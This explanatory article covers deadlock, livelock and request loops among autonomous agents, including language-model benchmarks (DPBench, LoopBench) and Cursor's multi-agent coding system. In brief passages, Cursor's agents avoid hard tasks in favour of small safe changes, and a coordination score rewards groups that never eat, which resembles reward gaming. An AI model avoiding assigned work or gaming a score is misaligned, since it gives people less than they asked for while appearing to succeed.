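# Deadlock and repeated requests between autonomous agents, and the timeouts, refusals, cooldowns and fallbacks that prevent them

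## How agents that need each other's replies stall or loop

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Some are language models with tools, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests. Others are robots, or ordinary software services that answer calls from other services. Many cannot finish a task alone. A coding agent may need a second agent to approve its change, a robot may need another to clear a doorway, and a payment service may need a balance that only the accounts service has.

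Agents that need each other's replies can stall, each waiting for another, or loop, exchanging messages without finishing anything. Engineers encountered stalls early, in operating systems that ran several programs at once. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) surveyed the first decade or so of work on the problem, including the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's name for it, the "deadly embrace".

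### Requests, replies and the wait-for graph

In a request-response protocol, one agent sends a request and another answers, refuses or stays silent. Software services usually do this through remote procedure calls, in which a client sends a request to a server and waits for the result. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas, 2025) models a common kind of service that handles one request at a time. The service is ready for a request, working on one, or locked, which means it is waiting for a reply from another service that it needs before it can answer its own client. Requests that arrive while it is working or locked wait in a queue.

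These rules alone can produce deadlock, a state in which no agent in a group can proceed because each waits for another member to act. Suppose an order service asks a pricing service for a total. The pricing service asks a discount service for the customer's rate, and the discount service asks the order service for past purchases to find out whether the customer is a regular. That last request sits in the order service's queue, which the order service will not read until the pricing service replies. Each request is reasonable on its own, but none of the three services can proceed. Rowicki and colleagues point out that such circular waits form more easily when different teams maintain the services and change them over time.

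A wait-for graph shows the ring. Each agent is a dot, and an arrow runs from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for. Here the arrows run from order to pricing, from pricing to discount, and from discount back to order. A closed chain like this is a circular wait. The shop's checkout page waits for the order service, so its arrow leads into the ring, but no arrow leads back to it. The page is also stuck, but restarting it would free none of the services, whereas restarting any service in the ring breaks the chain, provided that its caller learns of the restart. In a large system, dozens of services may be stuck behind a ring of three, which makes the ring hard to find.

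A ring of agents waiting on each other is deadlocked only if every agent in it needs the particular reply it is waiting for. Chandy, Misra and Haas (1983) separated two cases in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*. A program that has asked for several resources usually needs all of them, so one cycle of waiting means deadlock. A program waiting for messages may need only the first to arrive. For example, if the pricing service has also asked a backup discount service that is running normally, the ring through the main discount service does no harm. For this second case, Chandy and colleagues defined a deadlocked group by three tests: every member is idle, each waits only for other members, and no message between members is still on its way. They also showed how agents can detect deadlocks themselves. In the resource case, they do this by passing short messages called probes from each waiting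 agent to the agent it is waiting for.

### The four conditions, and why removing one is enough

Deadlocks over resources have the same shape. In the example that opens *System Deadlocks*, one task needs the disk and waits for it. A second task controls the disk, but is itself waiting for the first to finish updating a file. Neither task needs more than the machine has. Coffman and colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for this to happen:

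1. Exclusive use: only one agent at a time can have the resource.
2. Holding while waiting: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. No forced release: nobody can take a resource from an agent before that agent has finished with it.
4. Circular wait: there is a closed chain of agents, each holding something that the next one in the chain has requested.

They illustrated the conditions with cars that fill the four sides of a city block. Two cars cannot occupy one space, no car leaves its space until the next one is free, nobody tows cars away, and traffic runs in a ring. The three web services also meet these conditions if a service's capacity to handle requests counts as the resource. Each service handles one request at a time, keeps that request open while it waits for a reply, and cannot be forced to drop it.

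Deadlock requires all of these conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. If agents can share the resource, the second request succeeds at once and nobody waits. If waiting agents hold nothing, no agent can be waiting for another waiting agent, so the wait-for graph cannot contain a ring. If somebody can take a resource away from its holder, doing so once breaks the ring. If there is no circular wait, the arrows from any waiting agent must lead to one that is not waiting, because there are finitely many agents. That agent finishes and releases what it holds, which lets the agent before it go on, and so on back along the path.

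Removing any of these conditions has drawbacks. Two programs cannot safely rewrite the same file at once, so exclusive use often has to stay. An agent can ask for everything it needs in a single request and start only when it has it all, but then some resources sit idle for long periods, and the agent must know its needs in advance. Forced release works well for a processor, because the system can easily save and restore its state, but forcing the release of a half-written file may lose the work done so far.

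The most practical measure is usually to prevent the circular wait by giving all resources a fixed order. Each resource gets a number, and an agent may request only resources numbered higher than any it already holds. In a circular wait, each agent would hold one resource while waiting for a higher-numbered one held by the next agent. The numbers would then rise at every step around the ring and yet return to the starting number, which is impossible.

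The proof holds for any number of agents and resources, but it assumes that every agent obeys the rule. IBM's OS/360 operating system used a fixed order when it started jobs, but Coffman and colleagues noted that programs already running could still create a circular wait through a separate locking facility. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), in the textbook chapter *Common Concurrency Problems*, point out that the lock order in modern code is only a convention, which one careless programmer can break. The memory-mapping code of the Linux kernel opens with a comment listing ten groups of lock orders for programmers to follow. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, used the dining philosophers, Dijkstra's puzzle about diners who share forks, to test whether language models follow such a rule when a prompt states it.

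The textbook chapter cites a study of 105 concurrency bugs (errors that arise when several threads of a program run at once) in the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser and the OpenOffice suite. Deadlocks made up 31 of them. The study covered bugs that developers had found and fixed in mature programs, so it doesn't show how often deadlocks occur in new code or among language-model agents.

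### One example, three outcomes

Agent A holds a test server, agent B holds a database, and each needs both for five seconds to run its tests. At second 0, each sends the other a request for the resource it lacks. Messages arrive instantly, and an agent answers a request only by handing the resource over.

Suppose first that neither agent ever gives up. The wait-for graph has one arrow from A to B and one from B to A. Both agents are still waiting at second 10, and they will still be waiting after a week. All four conditions hold, so the agents are deadlocked.

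If both agents time out after 10 seconds, each withdraws its request, releases what it holds and starts again. A takes the server and asks for the database, while B takes the database and asks for the server. They repeat this every 10 seconds. After an hour they have sent each other 720 requests, 360 each, and neither has run a test. This is livelock, in which agents keep reacting to each other but none gets nearer to finishing. It is harder to notice than deadlock because anyone watching the traffic would see two active agents.

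The timeout ended the deadlock by removing one of the four conditions for it, since neither agent holds its resource forever, but it didn't guarantee that the agents would finish. The same thing happens to ordinary threads. *Common Concurrency Problems* shows this with a short routine that takes one lock, tries for another, and, if it can't get the second, releases the first and starts again. Two threads that run it with the locks in opposite orders can never deadlock, but they can both keep failing to get their second lock.

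In the last version, A times out after 10 seconds and B after 13. At second 10, A withdraws its request for the database, releases the server, and then requests the server again. B's earlier request for the server is still pending, so B gets it, runs its tests, and releases both resources at second 15. A, which held nothing while it waited, then gets the server, finds the database free, and finishes at second 20.

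The three-second difference works only under two conditions. First, B's old request must be served before A's new one. If A could retake the server at second 10, and B could retake the database at second 13, both agents would keep failing, just at different times. Second, the gap must be longer than a message takes to arrive. If news of the release takes four seconds to reach B, B will already have given up. Choosing different numbers by hand is awkward when there are many agents, so programmers commonly add a random delay before each new attempt. Backoff extends this idea by lengthening the delay after each failure.

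Under a fixed order, both agents must take the server before the database. A takes the server at second 0, and B waits, holding nothing. A then takes the database and finishes at second 5, and B finishes at second 10. Both are done ten seconds sooner, with no timeout and no discarded work. But this requires B to know from the start that it will need the server. If B finds out only after an hour's work on the database, it has to give the database back and start again in the right order.

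### Other ways of getting nowhere

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis, distinguishes livelock from oscillation, in which the agents' decisions repeat in a cycle. For example, a coordinator resolves one deadlock by reversing which robot waits for which. The reversal causes another deadlock, and resolving that one restores the original arrangement.

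A single machine can also be too busy to get anything done. *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1996) describes computers that, under extreme load, spend all their time handling the signals that announce new network packets and deliver none of the packets to the programs meant to use them. This is livelock in a looser sense, because no other party is reacting to the computer's moves, but it matters for agents because a flood of requests can have the same effect on whoever has to answer them.

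In starvation, one agent is passed over indefinitely while others are served. Suppose agents C and D need only the test server, for short runs, and each requests it again before the other has finished. Agent A follows the rule that it must get everything at once, so it needs the server and the database to be free at the same time. If the scheduler always lets the short runs go first, that may never happen. At any moment, the wait-for graph has an arrow from A to C or from A to D, but no cycle. Serving requests in order of arrival would end the starvation, but the server would sometimes sit idle while A waits for the database.

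The last failure, a request loop, needs only one persistent agent, which sends the same request again and again although nothing has changed that would alter the answer. Language-model agents are prone to loops of this general kind because they work in rounds: the model reads what has happened so far, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 projects built on language-model agents for rounds that could repeat costly steps without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model until it replied without requesting another web search. Nothing else could end the loop, and each round added to the text that the next call had to process.

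Forty-seven projects are under one per cent of those searched, but this share is weak evidence of how often running agents loop, because the search deliberately excluded loops that appear only in agents' messages to each other. Those loops have been observed in running agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own email accounts, a shared chat server and persistent memory, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. One of the paper's eleven main case studies describes agents wasting resources by looping. Because the researchers were trying to provoke failures, the case shows that such loops can occur in this setup, but not how often.

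### Why silence makes agents ask again

At second 10, agent A has asked for the database and heard nothing. The silence has several possible causes, and they call for different responses.

| What happened | What would help A |
|---|---|
| The request never arrived | Send it again |
| B is slow but will answer | Wait |
| B has decided against it and sent no reply | Ask someone else, or do without |
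| B has crashed | Get B restarted, or do without |
| B is itself waiting for A | Release the server |

A cannot tell these five cases apart. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994), in *A Note on Distributed Computing*, treated this as the main difference between a program on one machine and a program spread over several. On one machine, the operating system can usually detect that a part has failed and report it. Between machines, no common authority can do this, and a broken network link looks exactly like a broken computer at the far end. The sender also cannot know that its message arrived unless the receiver acknowledges it.

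*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers programs that exchange messages with no clocks and no limit on how long a message or a computation may take. In that setting, a program cannot tell whether another has died or is running very slowly. The paper proves that no protocol can then guarantee that the programs will reach agreement if a single one may stop without notice, even when the network loses nothing. Agreement is still possible in practice, but guaranteeing it requires further assumptions, for example about timing. A timeout relies on such an assumption. If A gives up at second 10, it assumes that a working B would have answered by then, which is wrong if B was doing a legitimate 12-second job.

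Of the five responses in the table, resending the request is the easiest to try, and it works when a message really was lost. Programmers therefore tend to resend whenever a reply doesn't arrive. Waldo and colleagues describe a hypothetical but familiar case in which a developer's program crashes whenever a work queue is slow to reply. The developer makes the program retry until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs then run two, three or four times, because the earlier requests had arrived and only the replies were late. A better queue would not have helped, since it could not tell a repeated request from a new one. Fixing the problem requires changing the protocol to give every request its own number.

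A language-model agent may also repeat a request because its next action depends on the text in its context. If no reply has come, that text is nearly the same as the text that led to the first request.

Giving up on a reply can also cause problems, as it did in Sun's Network File System, which let a workstation use files on a distant server as though they were on its own disk. Administrators could choose what happened when the server stopped responding. Under a "hard mount" the program waited until the server came back, so one crashed server could freeze many workstations, including some that seemed unrelated to it. Under a "soft mount" the program received an error after a time, and programs not written to expect such errors could easily corrupt their files. Administrators tried adjusting the time limit and the number of retries, without success. Waldo and colleagues report that hard mounts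 were almost universal by 1994. People preferred waiting indefinitely to a timeout that their programs could not handle sensibly.

Timeouts can also hide a deadlock. When services wait on each other in a circle and some of their requests expire, users see a system that is slow and sometimes fails. Rowicki and colleagues warn that the deadlock is then easily mistaken for a temporary performance problem. The circular dependency is still in the design, so the services can deadlock again the next time the same requests coincide.

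Designers have four main ways to handle a request that may go unanswered. A timeout is the longest time an agent waits for a reply before it treats the request as failed. An explicit refusal is a reply declining the request, ideally with a reason or a time to ask again, such as "in use until 14:30". A cooldown is a period after a failed request during which the agent may not repeat it. A fallback is what the agent does instead when a request has failed. For example, agent A might run its tests against a small local copy of the database.

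## Language models competing for shared forks

In the test-server example, two agents deadlocked because each took one resource and then asked for the other's. DPBench, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari first released in February 2026, tests copies of a language model on a circular version of this problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent can eat only while it holds both its left and right forks. At each of up to 30 timesteps, an agent picks one of four actions: grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. After an agent eats, the benchmark returns both forks to the table and the agent becomes hungry again.

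Each agent sees only its own state and whether the two forks beside it are free. Its prompt explains deadlock and asks the agent to avoid it, to help the group eat as many meals as possible, and to share the meals fairly. If two agents reach for the same fork at once, the lower-numbered one gets it. In one mode all five agents choose at the same time, and in the other they take turns and each sees what the agents before it did. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also ran versions in which an agent can send its neighbours a short message with each move.

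### Why identical choices close the ring

Suppose all five agents grab left at the first timestep. Their left forks are all different, so every grab succeeds. Each agent then holds one fork and needs the one its right-hand neighbour holds, so the wait-for graph is a cycle of five agents.

The agents would not have deadlocked if one of them had reached for the opposite fork from the others. Agent 0 has fork 0 on its left and fork 1 on its right, agent 1 has forks 1 and 2, and so on round to agent 4, which has forks 4 and 0. If agent 0 grabs right while the others grab left, agents 0 and 1 both reach for fork 1, and agent 0 gets it. Agent 1 gets no fork, and fork 0 remains free between agents 4 and 0. Each of them already holds one fork, so whichever picks up fork 0 next can eat.

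Copies of one model do not behave like independent coins. If each agent chose left or right by tossing a fair coin, all five would match only about 6% of the time (2 in 32). *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, a 2026 paper, formalizes the difficulty for agents that share a single policy (a rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities for its actions). Two such agents with the same observations choose from the same probabilities, so any difference between them must come from something else, such as a private random number. In a game that rewards players only when they all choose differently, agents with no randomness provably cannot reach the highest reward.

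*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in one-shot games without messages and found that they coordinate well when they have to make the same choice. When they had to make different choices, the open-weight models (those anyone can download) scored below the Nash benchmark, the score they would get if no player could gain by changing only its own choice. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studied the minority game, where agents repeatedly pick one of two sides and the smaller side wins. It links frontier models' shrinking advantage in that game to correlated choices among identical copies.

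A transcript in the first version of the DPBench paper shows how the agents' choices come to match. Three copies of GPT-5.2 found both their forks free. Each wrote that it would follow a consistent order and took its right fork, which ended the episode. The wording resembles the fixed-order rule, but that rule ranks the forks themselves, while "right first" is an order relative to each seat. With the numbering above, an agent that takes its lower-numbered fork first goes left in four seats and right in the fifth, which prevents the ring. The default prompt did not number the forks.

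A model that designs the rule for the whole table has an easier job. *TraceFix* (2026) uses a formal checker to find and repair errors in agents' coordination protocols. In its task with seven philosophers, the model wrote a correct ordered rule on the first attempt. DPBench is harder because five separate copies must each choose their own part in the solution.

### How often the models deadlocked

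Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran five models and a baseline that picks actions at random. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the second column gives the number of episodes used to calculate each rate.

| Player | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, all acting at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
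| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

When all five acted at once, four of the models deadlocked clearly more often than random choice, and GPT-5.2's deadlock rate was not distinguishable from random choice at this sample size. But random choice produced only 0.303 meals per timestep for the whole group, compared with about 0.45 for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok, deadlocks included.

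When agents took turns, most models never deadlocked, but neither did agents choosing at random, so avoiding deadlock in this mode takes no skill. The groups that never deadlocked ate between 0.048 and 0.115 meals per timestep, or 1.4 to 3.5 meals among five agents over a full episode. The most likely reason is that a timestep in this mode covers only one agent's turn, so each agent would move about six times in an episode and have few chances to eat or deadlock.

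Claude did no better with turns than without them. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a habit of choosing "wait" by default, which Grok shared to a lesser degree. They suggest, but did not test, that a prompt discouraging the habit would probably lower the rate. Waiting blocks a neighbour only when the agent already holds a fork.

DPBench counts a deadlock and ends the episode as soon as every agent holds exactly one fork and nobody can eat. By the definition in the last section, the agents are not yet deadlocked, because they can still release their forks. If one of them put its fork down, a neighbour could eat. If all five put their forks down and picked up the left ones again, they would be in a livelock. The benchmark stops before either can happen, so it measures how often a group enters a circular wait, but not what a timeout would do.

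The paper also counts running out of time as deadlock, which fits its published rates poorly. An episode that avoids a circular wait always lasts until the step limit, so the rule, taken literally, would make every deadlock rate 100%. Counting a timeout as deadlock only when some agent hasn't eaten wouldn't fit either, since groups of five that ate fewer than two meals between them had a deadlock rate of 0%. Some of Claude's 60% may be episodes that ran out of time, but the published rates don't separate timeouts from circular waits.

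### What brought Gemini's rate down

Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked most often, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari used it to test remedies. In every row below, the agents act simultaneously, and all but the last row have five agents.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Group meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| Prompt without a goal | 20 | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| Memory of the last three timesteps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 |
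| One message round | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three message rounds | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five message rounds | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Prompt to predict neighbours | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Random-delay prompt | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Grab-order prompt | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| Ten agents | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

The grab-order prompt numbers the agents and has even-numbered agents take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. No agent reaches for its second fork until it has the first. The agents can deadlock only if each one holds the fork on the same side and waits for the other. This can't happen under the rule because an agent with one fork always holds its first, and agents 0 and 1 start on opposite sides. Numbering the forks is a slightly different method that also prevents deadlock.

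It was also the most productive remedy, with exactly 22 meals in each of the 20 episodes. It spread the meals less evenly than most of the other remedies, scoring 0.409 on the paper's fairness scale, where 1 means equal shares and 0 means that one agent ate everything. The tie-break probably contributes to the unevenness, since an agent that always contests its first fork with a lower-numbered neighbour always loses, which would be a mild form of starvation.

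The random-delay prompt tells agents not to grab every time both forks are free, and to wait a turn or two now and then, especially early on. It removed deadlock too, but the group ate only about eight meals in an episode, slightly below the rate of random play. Part of this loss would come with any delay, because free forks go unused while an agent waits. With the prompt to predict neighbours, the group lost fewer meals. That prompt also tells agents to consider waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once, so prediction alone may not explain all of its results.

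Messages helped only when the agents could exchange several before moving. With a single round, each agent sends its message along with its move, and its neighbours read it at the next timestep. If all five agents grab their left forks at the start, the episode ends in deadlock before anyone has read a message. With three rounds, the agents announce their plans, read each other's and revise their own before acting. Each move takes four model calls per agent instead of one.

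The first version of the paper had results only from the single round, and drew the harsher conclusion that communication does not solve the problem and can make it worse. When agents could send messages, GPT-5.2's deadlocks rose from 5 episodes in 20 to 13, but Claude's rate barely changed and Grok's fell from 70% to 60%. The current version keeps the single-round results and adds longer discussions, tested only on Gemini. It drops the three-agent table, in which GPT-5.2 deadlocked 95% of the time, because random play with three agents deadlocks in about 60% of episodes.

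Larger groups did better because a deadlock requires every agent to make the matching choice. If even one agent does something else, a neighbour can eat. A full match becomes less likely as agents are added, just as ten fair coins all land the same way on average only twice in 1,024 tries.

### Newer models at the same table

The models in these tables are now out of date, and nobody appears to have run the same test on their successors. The closest test is in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), by the same researchers. Five copies of one model sat at the table for five rounds, each taking one turn per round in a shuffled order. Over 30 episodes per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53.3%.

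The setup had changed, so these results don't show that Claude improved from 60% or that GPT got worse from 0%. The turn order was random, the episodes were short, and eating had become a separate action. The prompt also numbered the forks and showed who held them, so an agent could have followed the fixed order from the first turn, but GPT-5.4's groups still formed a circular wait in more than half their episodes.

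Picking up two forks and eating takes three turns, so in five turns nobody could eat twice and a group could have at most five meals. Claude's groups averaged about 2.6 meals and GPT-5.4's about 1.4.

The results for Mistral-Small 24B, an open-weight model, are the clearest reason to count meals. It deadlocked in only 16.7% of episodes but never ate. The study's scoring formula gives one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, so a group that never eats can score 1.0. Mistral averaged 0.827, close to Claude's 0.866. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on this score. Afterwards, its groups ate less (0.008 of the theoretical maximum, down from 0.020) and deadlocked slightly more often, though one training run is not enough to establish that the score was the cause.

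### Learning to wait

In DPBench, the prompt or an extra round of communication makes the agents behave differently from one another. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a way to differ by themselves. Agents were arranged in a ring of 3, 5 or 11, and at every step each chose one of two colours, aiming to differ from both neighbours. The best possible result is one pair of matching neighbours, because two colours cannot alternate all the way round a ring with an odd number of positions.

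Every agent starts with the same colour. The obvious move is to switch to the colour that no neighbour is using, but if all the agents do this, they clash again in the new colour. The group can keep flipping like this for ever, which is livelock. The agents couldn't send messages, but each saw its own number, its neighbours' colours and the full history of both, and could write private notes that appeared in its next prompt.

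Parsaee and colleagues ran each setting five times for 15 steps. They scored each group on how close it stayed to the best result over the whole run, with 100% for staying at the optimum throughout and 0% for no improvement from the start.

| Agent | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Random colours | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
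| Switching colour with 30% probability | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), escaped the loop, while GPT-4.1, its smaller versions and o3-mini did not. The o3 agents' notes show that they began with the greedy rule, saw the colours flip, and then wrote themselves rules such as waiting one turn before switching in case the neighbours moved first. Later notes tracked which colours had caused fewer clashes. Once anything has broken the pattern, the agents' histories differ, so a rule that depends on history can work as a makeshift source of randomness. In one run on the ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, and the group had a single clash at the next step.

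The scores are less impressive than the notes. On the two smaller rings, o3 beat random colouring by three or four points, but a one-line rule that switches with fixed probability beat o3 everywhere. However, o3 did stand out for stability, almost never adding a clash after it found a good arrangement. Stability scores can still mislead, because GPT-4.1 Nano scored 98.7% on the ring of three with an arrangement that stayed as bad as it was at the start.

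Two small follow-ups suggest possible remedies. When the researchers pasted the notes from a successful o3 run into o3-mini's prompt, o3-mini broke the loop in two of three trials. Without the notes, it had failed every time. In a few runs on the ring of three, GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that when everyone keeps clashing, the agent with the smallest number switches and the others stay. This rule requires no randomness or waiting, but all the agents must be able to see the numbers.

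### Labels and random numbers that do not separate agents

A number or a label helps only if the agents derive a division of work from it. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight balls in at most ten steps. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. One agent was named Leader and the other Follower, but with no randomness in the models' output, the pair never finished, with or without these labels. The word "Leader" doesn't specify which balls belong to the leader, so both agents went for the same obvious ball, failed, and revised their choice in the same way.

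Yuan and colleagues calculated a limit on how much added randomness can help. If two agents draw independently from the same probabilities over eight targets, they collide at least one time in eight. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must avoid a collision with eight, six, four and then two targets left, so their chance is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%, whatever the model or prompt. To avoid collisions, Yuan and colleagues use a reasoning template that has each agent work out from the shared scene how the whole team should split the targets, then take the share that matches its label. In a mix of three settings, with some randomness in the output and extra steps to recover from collisions, the template raised the success rate from 40.7% with a plain reasoning prompt to 99.3%.

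These limits assume that the agents' random choices are at least independent of one another, but newer models' choices are not always independent. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, October 2026) tested groups of four separate copies of a model. Each copy decided whether to take part in something; ideally, a third of the group would. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long string of digits irrelevant to the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol tended to treat it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the range. When each agent had a private identifier, this worked about as well as independent draws. When all four saw the same identifier, they chose alike in 91% of groups, against 19% expected by chance.

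Different identifiers did not reliably prevent the problem either. A common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers made in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Groups with such identifiers took part 95% of the time instead of 33%. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced the problem, but 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

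This is a reason for caution about random delays. Gemini's 20 episodes without a deadlock show that a prompt can produce useful differences in timing, but agents that all see the same job number might draw the same delay from it and then grab forks at the same time. Ezaki and colleagues found it more dependable to put a separate random number in each prompt. GPT-6 Sol and two other models then took part exactly when their number was below one third, in all 768 answers. A program that starts several agents could likewise draw each one's delay in ordinary code and pass it to the agent as a fixed number of turns to wait.

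## Coding agents and services that hold locks and wait

In January 2026, the coding company Cursor published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin's account of its attempts to have many agents build one piece of software together. The article describes an early design in which all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status. The file had a lock so that two agents could not claim the same task.

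The agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take it when they already had it, and others edited the file without taking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. In a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help. The agents also had a tool for waiting explicitly on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

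Lin found that the lock was a bottleneck even when it worked properly. Suppose, for illustration, that each task takes an agent ten minutes and the agent holds the lock for four of them. One agent working alone would finish six tasks an hour. Only 15 tasks an hour can pass through the lock, so any number of agents together can finish at most two and a half times as many tasks as one agent.

With a single lock, almost none of this waiting is circular. If an agent crashes while holding the lock, the wait-for graph has many arrows pointing to the dead agent but no cycle. A cycle forms only when an agent requests the lock it already holds and the lock makes it wait, so that it is waiting for itself.

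Larger rings become likely once agents lock many files. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for agents, notes that an agent may hold a lock for minutes while the model works, whereas a database holds one for milliseconds. Agents also need locks on far more files because they read widely, for example by searching a whole repository. The paper concludes that deadlocks become routine under these conditions.

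### What Cursor used instead

Lin's team tried replacing the locks with optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the shared file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. No agent had to wait, and Lin found this simpler and more robust. The drawback, *CoAgent* notes, is that an agent that fails the check may have to redo all its reasoning and tool calls, whereas a database only has to rerun a short transaction. Cursor's agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes because nobody was in charge, which no locking scheme would fix.

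The team then gave the agents different roles. In the final design, planners divide the work into tasks and workers carry them out. Each worker has its own copy of the code, does not communicate with other workers, and sends the planner one report when it finishes. This removes exclusive use, one of the four conditions for deadlock, because workers no longer need the same file at the same time.

Conflicts can still appear when workers combine their changes. Cursor initially had an integrator agent to handle them, but hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it, so it became another bottleneck and the team removed it. They let workers resolve conflicts themselves and accepted a small, steady rate of errors. During a week-long run, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Cursor changed its models and instructions as well as its coordination, so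 this figure doesn't show how much removing the locks helped.

Separate copies don't prevent every error either. *Position*, a 2026 paper urging designers of multi-agent systems to prioritize concurrency control, gives an example. Agent A reads a file and spends a minute writing code that calls one of its functions. Meanwhile, agent B renames the function. Each agent does its job correctly, but the combined program fails to start.

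### Locks that expire

Where agents do need a lock, they can use a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, so that a crashed agent cannot hold it indefinitely. *LAP* (2026), a protocol that lets agents operate laboratory instruments, uses leases for this reason. If a second agent requests an instrument that is already leased, the refusal includes the holder and the expiry time, so the second agent can queue or try again later. Emergency stops work regardless of leases, because a lock must never prevent anyone from halting a runaway instrument.

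A program may still be working when its lease expires. Kleppmann (2016) described a program that takes a lease on a file, reads the file, and then pauses, perhaps while its system frees unused memory. If the lease expires during the pause and another program takes over, the first program can corrupt the file when it resumes.

A language-model agent can overrun its lease without pausing, because the model takes a long time to write. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system for sharing documents between agents with a default lease of 30 seconds. If the finished edit hasn't arrived by then, the system restores the last saved version and frees the lock. The paper reports that this can discard valid edits. It gives no formula for the risk at each lease length because it lacks a model of how long language models take to respond.

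Suppose agent A takes a 30-second lease on a settings file at second 0, reads the file, and needs 45 seconds to write a new version. The lease expires at second 30. Agent B then takes a lease, reads the file, and saves a change at second 40. At second 45, A saves a version based on the file as it was at second 0, which erases B's change.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an expired lease lets the scheduler give the work to another worker but does not prove that the previous worker is dead. The solution is to number the leases. Google's Chubby lock service, described in 2006, gives each lock holder a number to send with its requests, and the server receiving a request checks that the number is current. If A's lease is number 7 and B's is number 8, the file server has already seen number 8 when A's edit arrives at second 45, so it rejects the edit.

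B should send its number both when it reads the file and when it writes. Suppose B reads at second 31 and saves at second 50. If the read carried no number, the server would accept A's edit at second 45, and B's save would then erase that edit.

The numbers protect the file, but A still loses 45 seconds of work. A longer lease would prevent that loss but make everyone wait longer after a real crash. Renewing a short lease avoids both problems, though the program running the agent should probably do it, since agents that forget to release locks may also forget to renew them. Automatic renewal would, however, also extend the lease of an agent stuck in a loop.

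Leases do not reliably end a circular wait either, because the two agents in the test-server example could both keep renewing theirs indefinitely. Designers can check for circular waits before or while the agents run, or put a time limit on every wait.

### Checking the protocol before the agents run

*TraceFix* looks for circular waits at the design stage. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks and the channels the agents can use to send messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language that resembles pseudocode but has an exact meaning. A program called a model checker explores every order in which the steps could happen and every choice an agent could make, such as whether a reviewer approves a change or sends it back. If the checker finds a state in which no agent can act, it returns the sequence of steps that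 led there. The language model uses that sequence to repair the protocol, and the checker runs again until it finds no errors.

In one task, developers merge new features while another agent, the CI runner, builds and tests the code. In the initial protocol, a developer locked the repository and then requested the build server, while the CI runner locked the build server and then requested the repository. The checker found an order of events in which each agent held its first lock and waited for the other's.

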